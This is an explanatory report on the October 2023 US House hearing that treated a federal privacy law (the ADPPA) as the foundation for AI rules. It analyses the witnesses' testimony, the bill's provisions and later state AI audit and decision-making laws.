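# The October 2023 House hearing on privacy law as the basis for AI rules

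## The hearing and the privacy bill behind it

On 18 October 2023 a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on artificial intelligence (AI) and spent much of it on privacy law. The United States has no comprehensive privacy law that sets general rules for personal data across most of the economy. Federal statutes protect particular kinds of data, such as health and financial records, and 13 states had passed general privacy laws by the time of the hearing. The subcommittee's parent, the House Energy and Commerce Committee, had approved a national bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), in July 2022, but the full House never voted on it. Members and witnesses at the hearing discussed whether Congress should pass such a law before, alongside or instead of a law on AI.

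### The hearing of 18 October 2023

The Subcommittee on Innovation, Data, and Commerce titled its hearing "Safeguarding Data and Innovation: Building the Foundation for the Use of Artificial Intelligence". Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican, chaired it. Jan Schakowsky, an Illinois Democrat, was the ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. The full committee's chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Republican from Washington State, and its ranking member, Frank Pallone, a Democrat from New Jersey, also made opening statements.

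Five witnesses testified, according to the House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Hearing on "Safeguarding Data and Innovation"* (2023). Victoria Espinel testified as head of BSA | The Software Alliance, a trade association of business software companies. Amba Kak is executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research nonprofit. Raffi Krikorian was chief technology officer of Emerson Collective, an investment and philanthropic organization. Clark Gregg, an actor and screenwriter, represented SAG-AFTRA, the union of screen and broadcast performers. Jon Leibowitz had chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency and main federal privacy enforcer.

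The hearing was the committee's seventh on data privacy, by Rodgers's count, and the first in a series on AI that ran across its subcommittees that autumn. A hearing on AI and energy followed the next day, and in December the full committee questioned officials from three federal departments. The Republican majority saw AI and data privacy as one subject. In the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Energy and Commerce Full Committee Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a memo for the December session, its staff wrote that the patchwork of state rules confused consumers, left gaps in protection and hampered AI developers.

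The House could not have passed a bill that week because it had no speaker. Its members had removed Kevin McCarthy on 3 October. LaCasse reported in *US House subcommittee dives into privacy, AI legislative recommendations*, an article for the International Association of Privacy Professionals, that a floor vote on his successor interrupted the hearing. Pallone began his statement with the vacancy, then in its 16th day, and doubted that the committee could accomplish much while it lasted.

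The two parties' leaders held similar positions on the substance. Rodgers called a national privacy standard the "first step towards a safe and prosperous AI future", according to Privacy World's *Congress Growing Focus on AI Policy* (2023). She reasoned that AI runs on data, so Congress should begin with how companies collect it, intend to use it and secure it. At a March hearing, which the committee published as *Promoting U.S. Innovation and Individual Liberty Through a National Standard* (2023), she had already called for responsible data collection "so artificial intelligence is developed with our values". Bilirakis argued in October that all AI applications depend on "properly permissioned information", and that without a national standard bad actors could exploit people's most sensitive data.

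Pallone described in more detail what the law should contain. In the House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Pallone Stresses Need for Comprehensive, Federal Privacy Legislation at Hearing* (2023), he called privacy legislation "the bedrock of any AI regulation", provided that it included algorithmic accountability and data minimization. Data minimization is a duty to collect, use and keep only the personal data needed for a legitimate purpose, whether or not the person has consented. He contrasted it with notice and consent, which lets a company use data if it discloses the use and the person agrees, and which he called "wholly insufficient". His examples of harm were cloned voices that trick people into sending money, chatbots that leak medical records, and systems that discriminate against women seeking jobs and people of color seeking housing. He also wanted developers to test their models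 before deployment and Congress to keep the FTC fully funded.

Bilirakis's phrase suggests a system based on permission, and BSA, in announcing the hearing, also referred to giving users more control over their data. Pallone emphasized data minimization, which binds the company even after the customer has clicked "agree". The ADPPA, which all four leaders had sponsored, included elements of both approaches, but its central rule was minimization.

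### What the ADPPA would have done

Pallone, then the committee's chair, introduced the bill on 21 June 2022. Its final committee text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022), defines personal data broadly as any information that identifies a person or device, or that someone could reasonably link to one. The bill covered most businesses, telephone and internet carriers, and nonprofits, but exempted government bodies.

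Two exclusions from the definition matter for AI. The first is publicly available information, including anything on a website open to everyone. According to the committee's December 2023 memo, companies deploying large-scale models mostly rely on data harvested from the internet, so the bill would have been much more likely to cover a developer's customer records than the open web pages in its training set. It would still have covered public biometric data and public information that a company had combined with protected data. The second exclusion is employee data, which included job applications. The bill would therefore have largely exempted an employer that ran an algorithm only on applications it had received, and only to fill the job, although biased hiring was among the harms Pallone listed.

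Under the minimization rule in section 101, a company could collect, process or transfer personal data only as far as was "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to provide a specific product or service that the person had requested, or to serve one of 17 permissible purposes. Most of these were routine business needs, such as completing a transaction, authenticating users, honoring a warranty, stopping fraud and complying with the law. Others covered public-interest research, mergers and emergencies, and the last two allowed a company's own marketing and targeted advertising, within limits. Consent was not a permissible purpose, so a company could not avoid the rule by obtaining it.

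The bill's 17 permitted purposes did not include training AI models. A company could use data it already held to "develop, maintain, repair, or enhance" the product for which it had collected the data, or for internal research to improve that product. A bank that used recorded service calls to improve its own telephone service could reasonably have argued that this wording covered it. Selling a general voice model built from the same calls would be a secondary use, meaning the use of data for a purpose other than the one for which it was collected, and the 17 purposes did not clearly cover it. The bill left finer distinctions to FTC guidance.

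Stricter rules applied to 16 categories of sensitive data, including health information, biometrics, precise location, private messages and data about people known to be under 17. Companies could collect or process this data only where "strictly necessary", and advertising did not count as a reason. They generally needed the person's express consent to pass it to another company.

The bill would have given people the right to see, correct and delete their data and to take it elsewhere. The largest companies would have had 45 days to answer a request, most others 60 and small firms 90, with one possible extension. People could also have refused targeted advertising and some transfers of their data to third parties, but not transfers for the bill's first 15 permissible purposes.

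Section 207 was the part of the bill closest to a law on AI. It prohibited companies from using personal data in ways that deny people equal access to goods or services because of their race, color, sex, religion, disability or national origin. It made an exception for companies testing their own systems for bias. It also placed duties on the companies that use an AI system on their customers or applicants (deployers) and the companies that build one (developers).

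The deployer's duty applied only to a "large data holder", a company with at least $250 million in yearly revenue, the data of more than five million people or devices and the sensitive data of more than 200,000. If such a company used an algorithm in a way that posed "a consequential risk of harm", it had to carry out an impact assessment, a documented review of the system's possible harms and the steps taken to reduce them. In the assessment, the company had to describe the algorithm's design, purpose, training data and outputs, and state whether the algorithm was necessary and proportionate to its purpose. It also had to explain how it would limit harms to minors, harms in access to housing, work, credit, education, healthcare and insurance, and unequal effects on protected groups.

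Developers of any size who knowingly built an algorithm to handle personal data "in furtherance of a consequential decision" had to evaluate its design and inputs, including training data, before deploying it. The bill did not define "consequential decision", but its list of harms suggests the term meant decisions on access to something important, such as a home, a job or a loan. Both kinds of review went to the FTC within 30 days of completion, and to Congress on request. Publishing a summary was optional, and section 207 did not require an outside auditor. The law firm Mayer Brown (2022) observed that most state privacy laws then in force had no comparable duty to evaluate AI tools and submit the results to a regulator.

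| Who | What the ADPPA provided | When |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses and nonprofits handling personal data | Minimize data, answer individuals' requests, avoid discriminatory uses | From 180 days after enactment |
| Large data holders | Have an executive certify internal controls every year | From 1 year after enactment |
| Large data holders using risky algorithms | Conduct an impact assessment | Within 2 years of enactment, then yearly |
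| Developers of algorithms for consequential decisions | Evaluate the design and training data before deployment | Within 2 years of enactment |
| FTC | Open a Bureau of Privacy | Within 1 year of enactment |
| FTC | Publish guidance on section 207 | Within 2 years of enactment |
| Individuals | Gain the right to sue | About two and a half years after enactment |

The FTC, the states and individuals could all enforce the bill. The FTC could treat any violation as a breach of its rules on unfair or deceptive practices, which carries civil penalties. State attorneys general and state privacy agencies could sue in federal court on behalf of residents. The bill also included a private right of action, which let individuals sue companies for violations without waiting for a regulator, and recover compensatory damages and legal fees if they won. They first had to notify the FTC and their state's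 attorney general, and the bill left most arbitration clauses in force for adults.

The private right also didn't extend to the whole bill. It covered the rules on sensitive data, the individual rights and the ban on discrimination, but not the general minimization rule in section 101 or the duties to assess and evaluate algorithms. Enforcement of those last two provisions, which Pallone later called the bedrock of AI regulation, would therefore have depended almost entirely on the FTC and the states.

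The other half of the bargain was preemption, the displacement of state laws by a federal law on the same matter. The bill would have barred states from keeping or adopting any law "covered by the provisions of this Act". It exempted 19 categories of state law, including civil rights law, general consumer protection law, the privacy of employees and students, rules on facial recognition, and Illinois's statute on biometric data. It also preserved California's right to sue over data breaches, but would have displaced most of the rest of that state's general privacy law.

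### The vote and the objections

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the ADPPA on 20 July 2022 by 53 votes to 2 (*Roll Call Vote #137*, 2022). Both opponents, Anna Eshoo and Nanette Barragán, were California Democrats. Pallone, in his statement at the October 2023 hearing, and LaCasse both gave the result as 50 to 2. No comprehensive privacy bill had come this far in either chamber.

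The committee had tried to address some of the criticism beforehand. It amended the bill to let the California Privacy Protection Agency enforce the federal law and to cut the waiting period for private lawsuits from four years to two, according to the Hunton Privacy Blog's *House Committee Passes Comprehensive Federal Privacy Legislation* (2022). California's governor, its attorney general and the agency still objected. The agency considered the bill weaker than the state's own law, and it pointed out that Californians had set up and funded an expert regulator to carry that law out.

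The most important objection came from Nancy Pelosi, a San Francisco Democrat who, as Speaker, controlled what reached the House floor. Around the start of September 2022, she said that the bill should not override California's law. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress mulls data privacy bill that would void California's tougher protections* (2022) described her statement as a potential death knell for the bill. Leibowitz, however, would tell the October hearing that the bill's provisions were stronger than those of any single state. But Pelosi also wanted states to remain free to respond to rapid changes in technology, and a federal ceiling would have limited that freedom even if the bill was stronger than state laws in 2022. The Hill's *Pelosi expresses concern about how bipartisan data privacy bill could hinder California* noted that preemption was a sticking point for Republicans, so dropping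 it was hardly an option.

The main obstacle in the Senate was Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee. She found "major enforcement holes" in the bill and said that Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, would not bring it up, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Sen. Cantwell casts doubt on prospect of major data privacy bill*. Communications Daily (2022) reported her view that Congress could not displace state laws with a weak federal standard. She made these remarks in June, before the House committee shortened the wait for lawsuits, but she kept criticizing the bill after the committee's vote. The final text gives her criticism some support, because individuals still could not sue over the minimization rule.

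The committee formally reported the bill to the House on 30 December 2022, four days before that Congress ended, and it lapsed without a vote. Republicans then took the majority, and Pelosi could no longer block a successor bill. California remained opposed, and in February 2023 its governor, attorney general and privacy agency asked Congress to pass the ADPPA without its preemption clause. Privacy World reported that, by October, Rodgers was said to be preparing an updated version.

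### A reported consensus

Press accounts of the October hearing stressed agreement. The trade outlet MeriTalk described a "clear, bipartisan consensus" among lawmakers and experts that Congress must pass a privacy law before it can pass comprehensive rules for AI. The Hill reported that the panel pressed lawmakers throughout the hearing to advance the ADPPA. LaCasse wrote that questions about AI rules kept returning to the need for a privacy law, and that every witness supported the bill's objectives.

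All three accounts seem to show solid agreement that a privacy law was needed. There was less agreement on the order of legislation than MeriTalk's summary implies. Schakowsky wanted to revive the privacy bill and add AI provisions to it, covering both in a single law. In LaCasse's account, Kak thought the ADPPA's protections and existing regulatory powers might make a separate AI law unnecessary, while Leibowitz expected Congress to need one eventually, perhaps several years later.

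## The case for passing a privacy law first

Jon Leibowitz, Amba Kak and Raffi Krikorian all focused their written statements on the ADPPA, but for different reasons. Leibowitz thought a privacy law was the part of the work Congress could finish soon. Kak thought it would itself regulate AI. Krikorian, an engineer, supported the bill but described kinds of data collection that would be hard to regulate under it.

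### A law within reach

Leibowitz (2023), who once ran the FTC, discussed the agency's limits in *Why Enacting a Bipartisan Federal Privacy Law Would Lay the Foundation*. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices "in or affecting commerce", including fraud, identity theft and the misuse of data, whether or not they involve AI. He thought the agency could probably stop a company that had recently used an AI-generated Tom Hanks to sell a dental plan without the actor's permission. He was less sure it could act against a deepfake (a realistic fake video or recording made with AI) that deceives people without selling them anything, because it may fall outside "commerce".

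In its report on the ADPPA, the committee described other limits on the FTC. The agency must show either that a practice causes substantial injury that consumers cannot avoid and that benefits do not outweigh, or that a company broke its own promises about data, which no general federal rule requires it to make. The agency can rarely fine a first offender, and in April 2021 the Supreme Court unanimously took away one of its main ways of recovering money for consumers.

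Leibowitz wanted a law on AI, but he doubted that anyone yet knew what it should look like. The European Union planned to sort AI systems by risk, while some American states were looking at particular fields such as insurance and employment. In the month before the hearing, at least three Senate committees and one other House committee had held hearings on the subject. He concluded that a comprehensive AI law "may be several years away".

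A privacy law, by contrast, lay entirely within the committee's jurisdiction, and the committee's members had already negotiated a bill. That bill also contained much of what he expected an AI law to need, including risk assessments, data minimization and a ban on discriminatory algorithms. He counted three of the White House's five AI principles among the bill's core components: data privacy, safe and effective systems, and protection from algorithmic discrimination.

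He told members that they "can and should" work on a framework for AI while they tried to pass the privacy law. He said the privacy law "should not take that long," but Congress still has not passed one.

The deepfake example is a better argument for a separate AI law than for the ADPPA. The bill did not apply to individuals acting "in a non-commercial context", so it would have left much of the same gap. It also mostly exempted publicly available information, including the films or public videos someone might use to make a deepfake.

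### Privacy law as AI law

In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, Kak and Sarah Myers West, the AI Now Institute's managing director, made the stronger claim that "data privacy regulation is AI regulation". Kak delivered the statement for both of them. They argued that Congress already had many of the tools it needed in privacy, consumer protection and competition law, because existing law can regulate the data, computing power and labor that AI systems depend on. They wanted Congress to strengthen those laws first and then see which harms remained.

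Supporters of passing a privacy law first were suspicious of calls to start over with a new framework. They argued that writing one would take time, and that the delay would benefit the largest companies, which would also gain influence over what the rules cover. Their argument is strongest for harms that begin with the collection of personal data, and weaker for others, such as deepfakes made from public footage.

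Kak and Myers West supported their claim with cases from Italy, Illinois, the FTC and the Netherlands. The Italian case began on 20 March 2023, when a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily barred ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, from processing the data of people in Italy. It acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. ChatGPT returned in late April, after OpenAI disclosed more about its use of data and let users keep their chats out of training. Kak and Myers West argued that American agencies, which had no comparable law, could not respond as quickly.

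In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, partly because it found that the company had begun training its models without first identifying a legal basis. The court in Rome that heard OpenAI's challenge annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's main European base leads on cross-border cases, and Ireland's regulator had taken on that role for OpenAI nine months before the fine.

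The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken privacy law. That question now falls in principle to Ireland, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) described the annulled decision as the only final GDPR enforcement action on generative AI in Europe. The Italian case shows that a privacy regulator can force changes to an AI product within weeks, but after three years the case had not settled whether OpenAI's training was lawful.

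Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to get consent before they collect face scans and similar data. Clearview AI claimed to have captured more than 10 billion faceprints from photos posted online. The American Civil Liberties Union sued the company under the Illinois law, and a 2022 settlement permanently bars Clearview from offering its database to most businesses and other private parties. According to Kak and Myers West, the settlement did not restrict police outside Illinois, and police in Illinois could use the database after five years.

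The Clearview case is good evidence that limits on data can directly restrict an AI product. However, the limit came from a consent requirement in a state law, which the ADPPA would have left in force, and a private organization enforced it in court. Congress found it hardest to agree on state authority and private lawsuits.

In the FTC case, Amazon had kept children's voice recordings from Alexa, its voice assistant, indefinitely and used them to improve Alexa's algorithm. It had to pay a fine. Kak and Myers West saw this as enforcement of purpose limitation, the part of data minimization that ties the use of data to the reason for collecting it. Of their four cases, this one is the most relevant to AI training, and an American agency won it under existing law. But that law, a children's privacy statute, covers only children aged 12 and under.

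The FTC was also considering general rules. It had published an early notice on commercial surveillance in August 2022, and the proceeding was still open at the time of the hearing. According to Kak and Myers West, the notice covered possible minimization duties similar to those they wanted. Leibowitz noted that all three sitting commissioners would have preferred a statute to an FTC rule, and he agreed with them.

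Kak and Myers West reported that in 2023, drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola successfully used the GDPR at the Amsterdam Court of Appeal to challenge automated hiring and firing. The drivers relied on their right to see their data and to receive meaningful information about how a company processes it.

American drivers might have gained little from the ADPPA's version of the right, because the bill excluded employee data and counted many independent contractors as employees. The same exclusion weakens another point Kak and Myers West make, that minimization is particularly important at work, where employees cannot realistically refuse consent.

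None of the four cases depended on a general data minimization duty that protects adults. Kak and Myers West defended that duty mainly by reasoning. Hackers cannot steal information that a company never collected or has already deleted. As an example of careless retention, they cited American-managed databases of Afghan citizens' biometric data, which the Taliban obtained. AI adds another risk because some models unpredictably reveal personal data despite safeguards.

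A minimization duty also applies without any action by the customer. Kak and Myers West valued individual rights as a complement to such a duty, and pointed to Walmart's figures under California's law: 55,351 requests to stop the sale of personal information, 16,375 for access and 2,542 for deletion. These numbers are small for a retailer of Walmart's size, which suggests that few people use such rights and supports a duty that applies by default.

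### Data and computing power

Kak and Myers West also made an economic argument for minimization. Large AI models need data and computing power. In 2023 Google, Microsoft and Amazon dominated the supply of computing power, which most other developers had to rent from them. The same companies held data on enormous numbers of people. Good data can make a small model perform better than a larger one, so a company with better data may also need less computing power.

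The three companies could add to this lead by reusing data from their other services. Google, for example, could train models on data from YouTube, Gmail and Google Drive, and Microsoft on data from its business software. Their competitors depended more on the open web, which Kak and Myers West expected to become a less valuable source of data. Developers had already used much of it, and sites such as Reddit, Stack Overflow and X were starting to restrict access. A law that limited the collection of customer data and its reuse for training would therefore protect privacy and reduce the largest companies' advantage.

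Minimization could also have the opposite effect. A start-up with few customers has to obtain data from others, so limits on transfers may hurt it more than they hurt a company with a billion users. Kak and Myers West acknowledged that privacy and competition rules can undermine each other when lawmakers write them separately. They cited the EU's Digital Markets Act, which bars the largest platforms from using personal data across their services without consent. The ADPPA's minimization rule would have applied to companies of every size, although the FTC's guidance would have taken size into account. A privacy law also would not have changed which companies owned the computing power.

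### What consent and minimization miss

In *Testimony of Raffi Krikorian*, Krikorian (2023) explained from experience why consent fails. He had been a vice president of engineering at Twitter, which offered other websites a button for sharing their pages. The button also notified Twitter whenever someone visited a page that carried it. Twitter could infer people's interests from this browsing history, use them in its algorithms and sell advertisers access to them. Most users did not know this. Krikorian believed the company had acted in good faith, but said it was still very hard to ask for consent without making the product unpleasant to use.

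He supported minimization but warned that it "may be in direct conflict" with AI's need for data. Machine learning finds patterns that no person would think of, and it finds more of them with more data. The retailer Target, for instance, identified customers who were expecting a child by combining their purchases with demographic information. Krikorian considered it nearly impossible to trace how a particular piece of data affects an algorithm's decision.

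His point exposes a practical problem with the ADPPA's necessity test. Neither a developer nor a regulator can easily show whether a model needed a given record, so a developer could argue that it needed all of them. Kak and Myers West valued minimization rules because the rules "cut against prevailing incentives", so they would probably answer that the conflict is intended.

Krikorian also discussed data that neither consent nor minimization handles well. People publish photos and recordings of themselves, which companies such as Clearview can use to identify them and fraudsters can use to imitate them. He said the hearing alone would produce enough audio to clone his voice. Devices also record bystanders who haven't consented, such as a guest in a home with a smart speaker or a pedestrian filmed by a self-driving car. A program called Rewind silently recorded every video call its user joined.

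The ADPPA's text confirms much of this. It classed "the visual observation of the physical presence of an individual" in a public place as publicly available information, which probably exempted a car's footage of pedestrians. The bill would still have protected face templates made from that footage, because they were biometric data. It did not cover people who recorded their friends for private reasons. It would have given more protection to the guest near the smart speaker. The guest had not requested the service, so the speaker's maker would have needed one of the bill's permissible purposes to use the recording.

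Krikorian's own remedies mostly concerned users' choices. He wanted better digital education, clearer consent screens, tools for people to track their data from collection to deletion, and the option to use an app without personalization, even at a higher price. These proposals fit poorly with his statement that notice and consent "are failing us", and they would do little for a pedestrian who never sees a consent screen.

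### A floor or a ceiling

Krikorian wanted the ADPPA to be a "floor" for further protections and not a "ceiling", because the technology changes so quickly. He called for legislation that could adapt as problems appeared in particular areas or communities, and for others to add the protections their communities needed. He did not mention state law, but the bill's preemption clause would have made it a ceiling for the states on much of what it covered. States could still have gone further in exempted fields such as facial recognition and health information, and the FTC could have added new categories of sensitive data by regulation. But a state probably could not have set stricter general limits on the use of customer data for AI training.

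Leibowitz wanted more uniformity. He accepted that states can be "laboratories of democracy", but thought federal legislation on AI "far preferable to a patchwork of state laws". On privacy, he also listed consistency across jurisdictions among the ADPPA's strengths. But if nobody yet knows the best way to regulate AI, and a federal law is years away, there is a good case for letting states experiment in the meantime.

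### Training a model on customers' voice recordings

Suppose a company that sells a voice assistant has stored its customers' spoken requests for several years and now wants to train an AI model on them. Kak and Myers West wanted the law to limit this kind of secondary use.

Under the bill text published by the House, most of these recordings would have been personal data but not sensitive data. The bill counted voice prints, which identify a speaker, as biometric information, but not ordinary audio recordings. It protected private communications unless the company was the intended recipient, as it is when a customer speaks to its assistant. Requests that revealed an illness would have been sensitive, as would recordings of customers the company knew to be under 17.

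The company might have had to delete many of the recordings before it could train on them. Section 208 required companies to dispose of data they no longer needed for the purpose for which they had collected or processed it, unless the customer had expressly agreed to let them keep it. A request to set a kitchen timer, for example, serves its purpose within minutes. But the company could have replied that it still needed the recording to improve the assistant, a permissible purpose.

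The result would then have depended on the model's purpose. Better speech recognition for the same assistant would have fit the bill's allowance for improving products, and the company could even have used voice prints for it where "strictly necessary". A general voice model for sale to call centers would have been a different product, and according to the committee's explanation of the bill, any use outside the requested service and the permissible purposes was "per se prohibited".

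Many real projects would fall somewhere in between. The bill did not define "product", so a company might have trained one model, installed it in its assistant and then licensed it to others. It might also have described its assistant, search engine and office software as a single service. The allowance for improving products covered only data "previously collected in accordance with this Act", so it is unclear whether recordings made before the law took effect would have qualified.

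The private right of action did not cover section 101, so customers could have sued over voice prints and other sensitive data, but not over misuse of most of the archive.

The ADPPA would therefore probably have stopped the company from building a separate product with the recordings, as Kak and Myers West's argument suggests, but not from training on them to improve its assistant. It could have allowed the company to do much of what Amazon did with children's recordings to those of adults, provided that it kept them no longer than necessary. Allowing companies to use data for product improvement also weakens Kak and Myers West's competition argument, because a company with many popular products could have improved each of them with its own customers' data, while a new competitor would have had little data of its own.

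## The case for AI and likeness rules as well

Victoria Espinel and Clark Gregg both supported a national privacy law, but neither thought it would be enough. Espinel wanted Congress to pass an AI law at the same time, and Gregg wanted people to have legal control over their voices and faces. The two requests hardly overlapped, because Espinel's AI law would have covered decisions such as loans and job offers, not faked videos of actors.

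### Two laws, without waiting

In her written statement, *Testimony of Victoria Espinel* (2023), Espinel urged members "not to wait" on AI legislation. Leibowitz expected such a law to take years, but Espinel thought Congress could already write rules for existing risks and leave the harder debates for later.

Espinel's reasons were largely commercial. She told the hearing that legislation would increase trust in AI and therefore its adoption, according to BSA. She also warned that the European Union and other governments were about to set the rules for AI, and that the United States would have little influence over them without a law of its own. In 2021, BSA had published a voluntary framework for reducing bias in AI systems, after a year's work with its members. Espinel said such guidance was useful but "not enough".

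She proposed three duties for companies that develop or use high-risk AI systems. The first was to have a risk management program, meaning the policies, procedures and staff needed to find and reduce risks throughout a system's life. She suggested that companies base their programs on the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, had released earlier that year. The ADPPA contained no such requirement for AI.

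Companies would also have to carry out an annual impact assessment for each high-risk use, including an estimate of how much harm the system could do. Espinel noted that companies already knew how to do this. Privacy laws in Colorado, Connecticut and Virginia required similar reviews before a company sold personal data or used it for targeted advertising.

Finally, companies would publicly certify that they had met these requirements, and the FTC could read their assessments as part of an investigation. This was weaker than the ADPPA, which would have sent every assessment to the FTC. Under Espinel's version the public would learn that a company had done an assessment, but not what it had found.

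The ADPPA had left "consequential decision" undefined. Espinel wanted the law to define it as a determination about housing, employment, credit, education, healthcare, insurance or access to physical places open to the public. This would have made the law clearer and left most AI products outside the high-risk category. In an annex, she described software that forecasts demand at nearly 9,000 Walgreens pharmacies and a design tool that made an aircraft seat frame 56% lighter. Neither would have counted as high-risk. Nor would a cloned voice or a chatbot that leaks medical records, both of which were on Pallone's list of harms.

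Her wording also left a gap for systems that only advise. She wanted the duties to apply when a company designs or uses a system "to make" consequential decisions. An employer could argue that its software only ranks applicants and that a manager makes the decision. The ADPPA's duty on developers covered algorithms built "in furtherance of" such a decision, which would have been harder to avoid.

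### The bank and its software supplier

Espinel wanted the law to give developers and deployers different duties because they know different things. Her example of a deployer was a bank that uses an AI system to decide on loans. If the bank bought the system from a software company, that company could describe the training data and the system's limits, but it generally couldn't see what the bank did with the system after the sale. The bank would know how its loan officers used the results and what rejected applicants complained about.

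| | Software company (developer) | Bank (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| What it knows | Features of the training data, known limitations, intended uses | Actual use, human oversight, complaints |
| What it would write | A design evaluation | An impact assessment |

The division is sensible, but some problems appear only when someone reads both documents. If the software company had trained the system mostly on salaried borrowers and the bank then used it on self-employed applicants, the first fact would be in the company's design evaluation and the second in the bank's impact assessment. The bank would need the company's evaluation to see that the system might be unreliable for these applicants, but Espinel's recommendations to Congress did not include a duty to share it.

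### What BSA wanted changed in the privacy bill

Espinel praised the ADPPA as a baseline and asked for several changes. BSA's members at the time included Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, Salesforce, Workday and Zoom, but not Google, Amazon or Meta. BSA's members mostly sell software to other businesses, so a privacy law would often treat them as service providers, companies that handle personal data for a customer and on its instructions.

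She wanted a longer and more flexible list of permissible purposes. The 17 purposes in the bill did not clearly allow research projects that people had opted into, or tests of whether a product has worse results for some groups. The second omission was a flaw, because a bank may need data on race to find out whether its system rejects Black applicants more often. Section 207 excused such tests from the ban on discrimination, but section 101 did not list them as a permissible purpose.

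Espinel's request to accommodate purposes that "could arise" is harder to assess. With a closed list, a software company that found a new use for personal data might have to wait for Congress to amend the law. A flexible list would let it start sooner, but that use might well be training an AI model, which Kak and Myers West wanted the law to restrict. Espinel asked for flexibility that would not undermine the bill's safeguards but did not propose wording.

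Several of the other changes Espinel proposed concerned service providers. Their contracts often forbid them to look at the data they store, so they may not know whether it is sensitive. The bill's definition of a large data holder depended partly on how much sensitive data a company handled, which these providers could not count. Espinel warned that rules like this could push providers to inspect data they otherwise wouldn't. Changing such rules would benefit her members and also protect privacy.

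The most valuable change for BSA's members would have been to exempt service providers from the bill's civil rights rule in section 207. Espinel said the rule could make a provider responsible for a customer's discriminatory decisions even if the provider could not have known what data the customer had used. That would be unfair, but the exemption she asked for would also have covered a provider that knew about the discrimination or whose own model had caused it.

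The exemption would also have affected lawsuits. Espinel's version would have kept her members' duties as developers, which only the government could enforce, but removed the duty that a rejected applicant could have sued to enforce. She did support stronger public enforcement, including letting the FTC fine companies for a first violation.

### Who checks the assessments

The sharpest disagreement of the hearing began when Schakowsky asked Espinel and Kak how companies' impact assessments should be certified. LaCasse reported that Espinel compared an assessment to a report card, saying a company can fix any problems it shows. Espinel supported requiring companies by law to carry out assessments but opposed making them hire outside auditors, because there was "no accredited body" to approve the auditors and no agreed standard for an audit.

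Kak answered that companies would be "grading their own homework". She wanted them to publish assessments before releasing a system to consumers, and she did not want AI developers alone to decide what the assessments measured. She said there would be a very high risk that standards written by the industry would serve the industry.

Kak and Myers West set out stricter conditions in their written statement. They said evaluations should begin before release, continue while the system is in use, and not rely only on narrow technical measures or laboratory conditions. Independent researchers, civil society groups or federal agencies should carry them out, with enough money and legal protection to do the work. A company that failed to prevent the harms evaluators found should face strict penalties, and should have to abandon a system whose design made those harms inevitable. Kak and Myers West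 feared that without these conditions, audits would become a "superficial checkbox exercise" that helped companies avoid liability.

Espinel's practical objection was largely correct in 2023. An audit without an agreed standard may reveal little, and a company could choose the most lenient auditor. But a company's assessment of itself also lacks an agreed standard, and the assessor has a direct interest in the result. Kak's proposal was still possible without accredited auditors, since a federal agency could have reviewed the assessments, and her demand for publication did not depend on auditors.

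Some standards now exist. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organization, was published in December 2023, two months after the hearing. Outside bodies can certify companies against it, but it covers a company's procedures, so a certificate does not show that a particular lending model treats applicants fairly.

California has started to regulate AI auditors. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that his office described as the nation's first standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. One sets criteria for designating independent organizations to verify AI systems. The other requires a state registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date bars anyone unregistered from auditing compliance with state law.

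BSA opposed both laws, while OpenAI supported them. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported BSA's objection that California was creating its own system while national and international standards were still developing. This is consistent with BSA's preference for national rules. BSA opposed mandatory audits in 2023 because nobody accredited the auditors, and has since opposed a state's attempt to accredit them. The laws put Espinel's two missing pieces partly in place, but there is still no common American standard for judging whether an AI system is fair or safe enough.

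### Colorado's law and its replacement

Colorado came closest to enacting the kind of AI law Espinel had described. Its 2024 act gave separate duties to developers and deployers of AI systems used in consequential decisions, and required risk management and impact assessments. Businesses criticized these requirements as too broad, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

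The act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. Scace (2026) reported in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that on 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement while a lawsuit against it continued. Legislators introduced a replacement on 1 May. It passed the Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May, so the original act never took effect.

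The new law still distinguishes developers from deployers but moves away from risk management and impact assessments. It mainly requires companies to disclose information and gives individuals some rights. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), its duties begin on 1 January 2027 and cover decisions on education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare and essential government services.

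In Espinel's bank example, the software company would have to give the bank documents describing the system's intended uses, the categories of training data, its known limitations and how a person should review its results. These documents would fill the gap in her proposal by giving the bank the information it needed to notice a mismatch with its own customers. The bank would have to tell applicants that it uses the system. If it rejected someone, it would have 30 days to explain in plain language what part the system had played. The applicant could have incorrect data corrected and ask for a person to reconsider the decision. The law makes some allowances for creditors, so a real bank might meet some of these duties by following other rules.

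The attorney general enforces the law, and until 2030 must first give a company 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed. Individuals gain no new right to sue, but if they sue for discrimination under existing law, the new law sets out how to divide fault between the developer and the deployer. It also voids contract terms that would make one company pay for another's discriminatory acts, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). These rules answer Espinel's worry about service providers better than the exemption she wanted. A supplier can argue that it was not at fault if it could not have known about a customer's discrimination, but it can still be liable if it sold a biased model.

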